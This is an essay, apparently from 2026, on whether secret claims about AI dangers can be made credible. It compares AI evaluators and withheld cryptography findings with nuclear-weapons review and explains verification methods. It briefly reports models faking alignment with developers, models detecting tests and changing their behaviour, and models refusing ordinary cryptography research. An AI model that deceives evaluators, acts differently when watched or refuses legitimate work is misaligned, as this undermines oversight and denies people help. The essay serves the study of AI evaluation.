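Gyges wrote in September, before METR had published anything from its new position. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR's staff will contradict their hosts, but it is limited because METR still agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the company should stop training a model.

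Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to test its newest models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent. It had already acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal, saying that a pooled fund or the government should provide the money but that neither source existed yet.

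### Could a government body do the work?

Gyges preferred oversight that the government imposes on companies. The Energy Department's laboratories could provide it. They have secure facilities and cleared experts, and they have already worked on Anthropic's nuclear classifier. They would be less prepared to judge hacking tools or claims about AI research. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include understanding how tests of AI models go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Warhead designers have no special advantage in this, so the department would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who do.

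A standing panel like JASON would depend less on any one company than METR does. But JASON needed four weapons laboratory veterans to make its 1995 study convincing to the laboratories. In AI, the equivalent people work at the companies under review or recently left them.

Government reviewers would also need better publication rights than JASON has. METR could announce that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, whereas NNSA decided when the public could read JASON's unclassified plutonium summary. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of embedded evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can repeat a secret test, the public does not have to rely entirely on the first.

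## The withheld cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that their researchers had made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models, and that both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

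Much of the internet's cryptography uses pairs of keys. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt a message or check a digital signature, but only the holder of the matching private key should be able to decrypt the message or sign. The system is secure as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. For RSA, a widely used method, that calculation would mean splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, but a large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST, the US standards agency, has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics. The companies wrote that the weaknesses do not affect these standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

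### How the news came out

Rumors started in November. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the two companies had "bombshells" relevant to code-breaking. As others repeated this, the claim grew into a rumor that AI had found a much easier way to factor large numbers, which would threaten RSA.

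On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects secret American networks and breaks foreign codes, urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA and two other agencies attributed the warning partly to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

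Outsiders tried to work out the rest from this advice. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might be safe for now. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because even before the advisory the NSA had not approved those curves for its most sensitive networks.

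Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, went further, writing "Yes, we were briefed on something" and telling people to assume that it covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He soon walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). On December 3 the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter who said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed that report and added that Bitcoin had fallen about 15 percent in a day. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures, but nobody had published evidence that the findings put it at risk.

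On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reported that the government had asked them to pause the work and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

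A company can find a real weakness without being able to read anyone's messages. The best general attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A discovery that made it a million times faster would be a major result in mathematics, but the attack would still take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, or around ten million years on a cluster doing a trillion steps a second.

### Two separate discoveries

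The claims are more believable coming from two rival companies than from one, since either could gain by exposing a false claim from the other. But the companies did not say they had found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither result confirms the other, and together they support only the broader claim that the newest models can find such flaws.

The second company may also have heard a rumor that an attack existed and known roughly where to look. That would make its model's achievement less impressive, but it would hardly weaken the evidence for the flaw, because the attack works regardless of where the idea came from. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

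Published results make the claim more plausible. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes a weakness that Claude Mythos Preview found in July in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Working largely alone for about 60 hours, the model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest test version, this reduced the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers had reason to defend it, but they confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK from NIST's evaluation.

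Anthropic was also more open about another result, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. It showed the work to a group of outside cryptographers and to the government before publishing it on November 30. For the withheld findings, the joint statement mentions consultation only with the government.

### The British confirmation

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on December 3. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use but would not identify them. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

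The NCSC's staff could probably tell whether a discovery was new to the classified literature as well as the open one. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, where a mathematician secretly devised an equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before RSA's inventors announced it.

Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. Martin's report doesn't explain how the NCSC decided that the discovery was valid. If British mathematicians received the full method, they could have checked each step or tried it on a small key, and their verdict would not depend on trusting the NSA. If they received only a briefing, they were mostly repeating the American conclusion. The public can't tell which happened, so the NCSC's confirmation should count as less than an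 independent check.

The prime minister's office then said that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026). This adds little, since the office presumably relied on the NCSC. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems. It may have considered that date early enough, but the decision does not support the more alarming interpretations.

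### The companies' own deadlines

Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. These changes require money and engineers' time, which makes them better evidence than a press release. Outsiders can also check part of the work, because anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which key-agreement method the connection uses.

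The companies would have had to make this change eventually, so the precaution mainly required them to make it sooner. They also benefit from publicity about how capable their models are. More importantly, an expensive precaution shows that a company believes its claim, not that the claim is true. Livermore's scientists, for example, believed their X-ray laser readings until Los Alamos calibrated the reflectors.

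The NSA's advice deserves some weight for a similar reason. An agency that breaks codes could exploit a secret weakness in foreign communications, and it gives up some of that advantage by telling everyone to change methods. But the NSA already wanted American networks to adopt the new standards.

On this evidence, at least one of the weaknesses is probably real. Its severity is much less certain, because people close to the withheld findings gave the public very different impressions of them.

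Outsiders may also become less able to check such claims. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026) wrote on December 8 that AI models had begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research, and that Anthropic had just announced broad new restrictions on using its models for cryptography. He considered the safety concerns legitimate but feared that the restrictions could stifle independent research. If he is right, the people best able to find a withheld flaw independently, or to show that it does not exist, will have weaker tools than the companies making the claims.

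### Public challenges

A company can sometimes prove that it has a secret method by using it on a problem that someone else has chosen. For digital signatures, a public challenge would work like this:

1. Cryptographers with no ties to the company create a new pair of keys that protects nothing. They publish the public key and keep the private one secret.
2. They choose a message that the company could not have predicted.
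3. The company uses its method to sign the message without the private key.
4. Anyone checks the signature with the public key and ordinary software.

To test decryption, the cryptographers would instead encrypt a random message and ask the company to read it.

In *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008), Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues used a similar demonstration to expose a real danger. They exploited a flaw in MD5, a method then used in the certificates that prove a website's identity, to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. They gave it an expiry date in 2004 so that nobody could misuse it, and held back details of their improved technique for several months. Other experts could examine the forgery and see that the attack worked.

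If VandeHei is right that Anthropic and OpenAI had not cracked encryption, they could not have met a full-strength challenge. They could have tried a smaller key, but then they would have had to show that they succeeded because of a better method and not just more computers. For example, an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, but it came from coordinating computers, not from a new algorithm.

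A time limit helps with this problem. The best general attack on a 160-bit elliptic curve takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 38,000 years at a trillion steps a second. If a company solved such a challenge within a day, it would most likely have a better method. The 160-bit curve would need the same structure as the real one, because some attacks work only on curves of a particular form. The challenge would also reveal which algorithm was weak, and the companies wanted to hide that.

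### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With a good one, nobody can work backward from the string to the file or find a second file that gives the same string. A company can use this to fix a claim now and reveal it later:

1. It writes a full description of the attack and adds a long random number, so that nobody can test guesses about the contents.
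2. It calculates the hash of this file and publishes it.
3. After most users have moved to safer methods, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone recalculates the hash and confirms that the file has not changed.

The hash proves that the description existed by a certain date and prevents the company from improving its story afterward, but it can't show whether the attack works until the company reveals the description. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a hash before learning of the other's work, the public could eventually have seen whether they had found the same flaw independently. The joint statement contains no hash. Publishing one even now would have little downside and would let historians compare the December claims with what the companies knew.

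In 2007 Stevens and two other researchers showed how a commitment can be faked. They published an MD5 hash and announced that it committed them to a prediction of the next US presidential election, but they had prepared twelve documents naming different winners, all with the same hash. A sound hash function prevents this trick, but a dishonest forecaster could still publish twelve hashes in different places and reveal only the document with the correct prediction. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments someone has made.

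### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the idea in the 1980s. In their joint statement, the companies cited Goldwasser's view that slowing research won't stop adversaries.

Suppose a company has calculated someone's private key, x, and wants to prove it without revealing x. In one older kind of cryptography, the public key y is the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, where g is a public number and p is a large prime.

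1. The company picks a random secret number r and sends the checker t = gʳ.
2. The checker tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the company reveals r, and the checker confirms that gʳ = t. If it lands tails, the company reveals s = r + x (reduced to its remainder after division by p − 1), and the checker confirms that gˢ = t × y.
4. They repeat this with a new r each time.

With p = 23, g = 5 and x = 6, the public key is 8. If r = 3, then t = 10. On tails the company reveals s = 9, and the checker finds that 5⁹ and 10 × 8 both leave a remainder of 11 when divided by 23.

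A cheat who doesn't know x can prepare an answer for heads or for tails but not for both, because anyone who had both answers, r and s, could subtract one from the other to get x. The cheat therefore passes each round half the time, and passes 20 rounds in a row about once in a million attempts. The checker learns nothing about x, because each answer alone is a random number.

Cryptographers can extend this to hide which of several keys someone has broken. Outsiders could publish ten test keys, each using a different algorithm, and a company could prove that it knew at least one of the private keys without revealing which. This would have suited Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not want to name any algorithm. The company would still need an attack that worked in practice on one of the test keys, and each key would have to be strong enough to resist known methods in the time allowed.

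Some researchers already use zero-knowledge proofs to withhold dangerous results. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google kept a major quantum computing result secret to prevent misuse, and judges that the secrecy "backfired". A zero-knowledge proof covers only the exact statement the researchers wrote down, so readers still have to decide whether that statement supports the headline claim.

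*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that uses the same mathematics to let a developer commit to an AI model and then prove that a given response came from it. An evaluator could use such a proof to confirm that a company had not substituted a weaker model during a safety test.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Arms control inspectors have a similar problem. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it presents are real warheads, but the country can't let them learn the design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their protocol compares each object with a warhead that inspectors have reason to trust, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile.

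1. The country secretly prepares two identical sets of detectors, which record neutrons as bubbles in a gel. It preloads each detector with a number of bubbles equal to an agreed total minus the number that a real warhead should add at that position.
2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the trusted warhead and which behind the object under inspection.
3. The operators send a beam of neutrons through both.
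4. The inspectors count the bubbles. If the two objects match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and a real warhead should add 1,200 bubbles at one position. The country preloads that detector with about 3,800, so the inspectors see about 5,000 there and everywhere else, and learn nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake would let through too many or too few neutrons in some places. If the country adjusted one set of detectors to hide a fake, there would be a 50 percent chance that the set ended up behind the real warhead, where the adjustment would show.

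Random variation limits how small a difference the inspectors can detect. A total of 5,000 bubbles typically varies by about 71 (the square root of 5,000), or 1.4 percent. The preloaded numbers must vary randomly too, or the amount of variation would reveal something about the design.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations of an unclassified test object. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico demonstrated the method in a laboratory with arrangements of metal cubes. The method can show that two objects match but can't show that either would explode, so two identical W52s from the defective first batch would have passed.

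### Which dangerous claims allow such proof

These techniques work when someone can state the claim precisely, a stranger can set or check the task, and success harms nobody.

| Claim | Harmless evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A company can break an encryption method | A signature that matches a stranger's test key | Whether others have the same method |
| A company has found a flaw in common software | A hash now and the full description after the repair | Whether the flaw is real, until the company opens the hash |
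| A particular model gave a particular answer | A cryptographic proof | Whether the answer is correct or dangerous |
| Two objects are warheads of the same design | A neutron comparison | Whether either would work |

Claims about a warhead's yield are hard to verify by demonstration, because the direct demonstration is a nuclear explosion. Claims that a model or method cannot do something are also hard to demonstrate. A company can show that its model failed a challenge, but the company may not have tried hard to make it succeed, and someone else may soon find a better way to use the model.

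There is no comparable harmless way to demonstrate that a model can help make a weapon. A stranger could ask it for a working design, but a correct answer would itself be dangerous, and checking it would take a weapons expert or an attempt to build the weapon. A hash would not help, since the company could never safely publish the file. A cryptographic proof could assure a cleared expert that the answer came from the right model, but the public would still have to trust the expert's assessment of the answer. Evaluators can test a model on a safer substitute, such as a harmless laboratory procedure, but critics can dispute whether skill at the substitute carries over to the weapon. The public still depends on people with access to the evidence, such as the NNSA staff who tested Claude or the reviewers embedded in AI companies, to assess these claims.

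## Can such review make a secret danger claim credible? The cases compared

Most readers can't check the withheld cryptography findings, so they have to judge the people vouching for them. The same has been true of nearly every American claim about nuclear weapons. The table compares the nine cases. "Insiders" are staff of the laboratory or company that made the claim, and "officials" are cleared people outside it.

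| Case | Reviewers | Their independent tools | Who could suppress the result | Decisive test? | Audience persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, 1952–1992 | The rival laboratory | Its own designs and codes | The government | Yes, nuclear tests | All three, that the weapons generally worked |
| X-ray laser | Los Alamos; later GAO | A different measurement at Los Alamos; none at GAO | Livermore's director | For brightness, but not for Super-Excalibur | Insiders, on brightness |
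| 1987 testing dispute | Ray Kidder | None; he used the laboratories' records | Livermore's director, though Congress had asked for Kidder by name | No | Some legislators |
| 1995 test ban study | JASON, with four laboratory veterans | None; it used old test data | The Energy Department | No | Probably the administration, but not most senators |
| W76 | A Livermore team; Richard Morse as critic | Livermore's codes | Laboratory managers and NNSA | Not after 1992 | Officials, but not Morse's group |
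| Annual assessment | The other laboratories' experts | The rival laboratory's codes | Nobody before it reaches Congress, but the public never sees it | Not after 1992 | Apparently officials |
| Pit aging | JASON | None; it used the laboratories' measurements | NNSA | No | Officials at first; Los Alamos later disagreed |
| AI models | NNSA, AISI, METR and others | NNSA's prompts, AISI's simulated attacks | The companies and NNSA | Partly for hacking, but not for help with weapons | Some of the public, on hacking |
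| Cryptography findings | US and British agencies | Unknown | The companies and the US government | Possible, but nobody has held one in public | Officials |

All three audiences accepted the main claim only during the years of nuclear testing, and the explosions probably persuaded them more than any review did. Since then, reviewers have mostly persuaded officials. Livermore revised its X-ray laser figures after Los Alamos took its own measurements. GAO and JASON took no measurements, and people who disagreed with them usually kept their opinions. Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a reviewer with independent tools can persuade people whom a reviewer relying on someone else's data can't.

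### The argument for transfer to AI

The case for having trusted experts vouch for AI companies' secret claims rests on five premises:

1. Qualified reviewers exist outside the team that made the claim.
2. They see the evidence.
3. They can disagree safely.
4. Their verdict reaches the public unaltered.
5. The public can judge their record.

If all five are true, a reader has good reason to believe an endorsed claim without seeing the evidence, because a competent person would probably have objected publicly if it were false.

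### Qualified reviewers

The nuclear program had few real peers, and Livermore took about three years to become one. AI companies have more peers because several build similar models. brainai-pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models for false statements, misaligned behavior and weak safeguards, and published the findings. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's warheads, but the public can't read the results.

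Reviewers who are both expert and independent are scarcer. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed that a leading AI conference set up a confidential panel to check evidence that authors can't publish. They acknowledged that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the companies under review. Their panel would therefore admit only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. Members would have to withdraw from cases involving anyone they had worked with in the past five years.

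Such rules make a panel more independent but can leave it with less expertise. Similar rules might have kept the warhead designers Seymour Sack and John Richter off JASON's 1995 study, and their signatures made the study hard for the laboratories to dismiss.

Good reviewers also make mistakes. FAS observed that JASON's expertise and independence do not guarantee that it is right. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship* calls such groups "often wrong, sometimes very wrong", especially when a sponsor asks overly narrow questions.

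### Access to the evidence

Warhead reviewers usually saw secret records, but the laboratories or the sponsor often chose which ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a related problem for AI evaluators, who tend to miss risks when they see only a model's answers. Deeper access, such as to training data or the model's internal workings, would help, but developers worry that it would weaken their security. Researchers also disagree about how to conduct outside evaluations, what to cover and how to disclose the results.

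*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators get the same access as company employees who do similar work. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes fairly close to this, while Transluce has said that its access at OpenAI does not.

Even employees may not see everything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Anthropic promised its "regular-clearance staff" summaries of its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, with highly sensitive information removed. An employee with regular clearance who doubted an evaluator's conclusion might therefore be unable to check it.

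### Safety in disagreeing

Roy Woodruff's experience would discourage most people from raising similar objections. He said that after he objected to the claims about the X-ray laser, Livermore forced him out of his post and demoted him to entry-level status. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data* reported that the University of California agreed to give him a "suitable" job, but by then the dispute was public. The newspaper also reported that he put his house up for sale in 1988 in case his position became "untenable".

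Kidder was better protected because Congress had asked for his opinion, and reviewers in today's yearly exchanges are safer because no funding depends on the results. But the legal protection for laboratory directors still doesn't cover their staff.

Outside AI evaluators are in a better position than Woodruff was. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic, which had no power to demote anyone at METR. But Anthropic could still end its arrangement with METR, as the Pentagon tried to end its own with JASON in 2019. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls for "structural independence" from developers, because evaluations are expensive and often depend on access that only the developer can give.

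### An unaltered verdict

This premise failed repeatedly in the nuclear cases. NNSA initially blacked out JASON's two-page summary on plutonium before releasing it, and Liang reported that the agency was still withholding the full study. The deputy energy secretary ordered an internal review of the pit production program in August 2025, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued in July 2026 to obtain it.

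Officials can also confuse the public by issuing more than one verdict. The three-agency statement on the cryptography findings was fairly reassuring, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be true, since a serious flaw may take years to exploit. But Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

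The government is preparing to make more secret judgments about AI. An executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework that gives agencies early access to advanced models. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the standards for judging the models were still classified that August. The Next Web reported that the thresholds for deciding which models to cover were also classified.

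The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would have to take the word of the White House and the companies, with no independent scholarship to check it. Hiding the test questions makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. Cato also expected the identities of the evaluators and participating companies to stay secret, which that reason doesn't justify.

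*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a stricter rule for private evaluators. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months, keep editorial control and accept only narrowly defined redactions. Developers would have to publish their planned responses. METR's heavily redacted assessment at Anthropic did not meet this standard.

### A record the public can judge

The Federation of American Scientists once noted that JASON's impact was hard to assess because the group did not publicize its membership, held closed meetings and produced mostly classified reports. The laboratory directors' secret letters are no easier to assess.

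Unclassified forecasts are more useful. George Miller, who later became Livermore's director, argued in 1987 that the United States could not keep its warheads reliable in the long run without nuclear tests. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, he wrote that the country had retained confidence in its stockpile since 1992 without any test that produced nuclear yield. Readers can compare the two statements and give Kidder some credit for forecasting the opposite.

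Leaks can help too, but nobody can depend on them. The Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* relied on an engineer at the factory to correct NNSA's premature announcement about the first refurbished W76.

AI evaluators have short track records but could build them faster than weapons scientists can. An evaluator who predicts in writing how well a new model will find software flaws may learn within months whether the prediction was right, while a scientist who predicts how an 85-year-old pit will behave may never find out.

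### How much an endorsement is worth

In a hypothetical example, companies make 1,000 secret claims, and 200 of them are true. A reader with no other information should give each claim a 20 percent chance of being true. A reviewer endorses 90 percent of the true claims (180) and 30 percent of the false ones (240). An endorsed claim then has a 43 percent chance of being true (180 ÷ 420).

| What the reader knows | True claims that fit | False claims that fit | Chance that the claim is true |
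|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer looked and endorsed it | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Two independent reviewers looked and both endorsed it | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| Three looked and at least one endorsed it | 200 | 526 | 28% |
| Three looked and exactly one endorsed it | 5 | 353 | 1.5% |

Suppose that a sponsor secretly asks three independent reviewers and reports only that one endorsed the claim. A reader who thinks there was just one reviewer will put the chance that the claim is true at 43 percent. A reader who knows that the sponsor asks three reviewers and reports only an endorsement should put it at about 28 percent, because at least one of three reviewers will endorse most false claims by chance. If the other two declined to endorse it, the full results would be strong evidence against the claim and would reduce the chance to 1.5 percent, but the sponsor's report makes them look like support.

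A public list of every review a sponsor orders would expose this practice without revealing any secrets.

The 69 percent figure also depends on the reviewers being independent. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's answer half the time, two endorsements raise the chance to only 52 percent.

Adding reviewers may help less than finding a stricter one. If a reviewer endorsed only 5 percent of false claims, that reviewer's endorsement would raise the chance that a claim is true to 82 percent, which is higher than two endorsements from the original reviewers would raise it. Nobody has published such error rates for JASON, METR or the weapons laboratories, so readers have to guess how strict their reviews are.

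### Differences between nuclear and AI review

AI reviewers can repeat their tests far more cheaply than the weapons laboratories could. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview attempt one simulated attack ten times, whereas the laboratories usually exploded a given warhead design fewer than ten times in total. If the developer allowed it, a second evaluator could rerun the same simulation with the same model, which is the closest any of the nine cases comes to ordinary scientific replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's 2025 policy half marks on this point because the policy did not require third parties to replicate its results.

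Models also change much faster than warheads. In November 2026 METR published its view of the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15, nearly four months earlier. A four-month delay hardly matters for a W76 built in the 1980s, but an AI company can train a more capable model in that time. Even an accurate endorsement of an AI model therefore soon goes out of date, so reviewers have to repeat their work often.

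Warhead scientists can also draw on the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. AI evaluators have no comparable archive to show how well test results predict real-world harm, and companies release little of what they have. AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in a 2025 index cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues. Six major developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for disclosing information about their models.

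Another difference is that a warhead behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, while AI models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that the field lacks evaluation methods robust to this. Even an evaluator with complete access could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the tests.

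Commercial motives make less difference than they may seem to. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and investors, but Livermore also competed for money, and its X-ray laser program depended on officials believing in the weapon. The AI companies do have more ways to profit, because they can sell the model as soon as they persuade people that it is safe.

### Published views on the analogy

Supporters of the comparison often have goals other than making secret danger claims credible. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. It points out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no one else has been widely reported to have them. This is weak evidence that secrecy works, because a bomb also requires scarce material and large factories, and the article acknowledges that atomic weapons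 needed infrastructure as well as discovery. Even if classification slowed the spread of dangerous AI, it would make claims about that AI harder for the public to check.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the same law in discussing how governments could enforce limits on AI development. It suggests that risky organizations submit results to a verification authority before publishing them, and that outside tests check models for unexplained improvements, which could reveal forbidden research. These reviewers would mainly have to convince governments that their rivals were keeping an agreement, so the public's doubts would matter less.

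Vishwarupe and colleagues come closest to addressing the question of credibility. They list classified peer review, medical ethics boards and the teams that handle software flaws as proof that experts can examine evidence in confidence. The nuclear cases partly support them, since cleared reviewers caught errors but did much less to persuade outsiders.

Their proposal partly allows for this by linking the strength of a claim to how it was reviewed. Authors who release their evidence may make a claim at full strength. Those who show it only to a confidential panel may make a strong but qualified claim, and must publish a summary of the methods and results and explain each redaction. A claim that not even a confidential panel can check may appear only as background, and authors may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. By this standard, a reader should give little weight to NNSA's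 tests of Claude, whose results are secret.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) rejects the comparison with the nuclear arms race, arguing that AI is a support function, not a weapon, and that AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, can't produce "tangible illustrations of their capabilities". That contrast is much weaker now that AI models can complete simulated attacks and the weapons laboratories no longer conduct nuclear tests. For hacking, at least, AI companies can now demonstrate a capability more easily than the weapons laboratories can.

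### Claims of danger and claims of safety

A single success can prove a claim of danger. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has that ability, however many earlier attempts failed. For some claims, a company can provide this proof without disclosing its method.

A claim of safety has to cover everything that anyone might try. Suppose that evaluators make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all fail. At the 95 percent confidence level, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who also made 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a more skilled attacker would have a better chance.

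In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is a good standard for safety claims, but it is hard to apply to a secret model that only a few evaluators can test for a few weeks. The two companies' own findings also show its limits, because years of public attempts had apparently missed weaknesses that had always been in the mathematics.

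Most nuclear review since 1992 has dealt with assurances of this kind. A laboratory director who writes that no test is necessary is claiming that no undiscovered defect is serious enough to require one. The annual assessment is therefore a better model for judging claims that an AI system is safe than claims that it is dangerous.

The cases also differ in how much confidence people need. A precaution that would prevent a loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. Even at the 28 percent in the earlier example, the precaution is worth taking if the loss would be more than about 3.6 times its cost. Weak endorsements may therefore be enough to justify moving to safer cryptography.

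Releasing a model requires much more confidence if a mistake could do great harm. Suppose the harm from releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. Release then makes sense only if the model is at least 99 percent likely to be safe. A reader who starts at 80 percent, and trusts reviewers as strict as those in the first example, would reach 92 percent after one endorsement, 97 percent after two and just over 99 percent after three. The reviewers would have to be independent. If they relied on the same tests, and the model behaved differently when it detected those tests, the second and third endorsements would add almost nothing.
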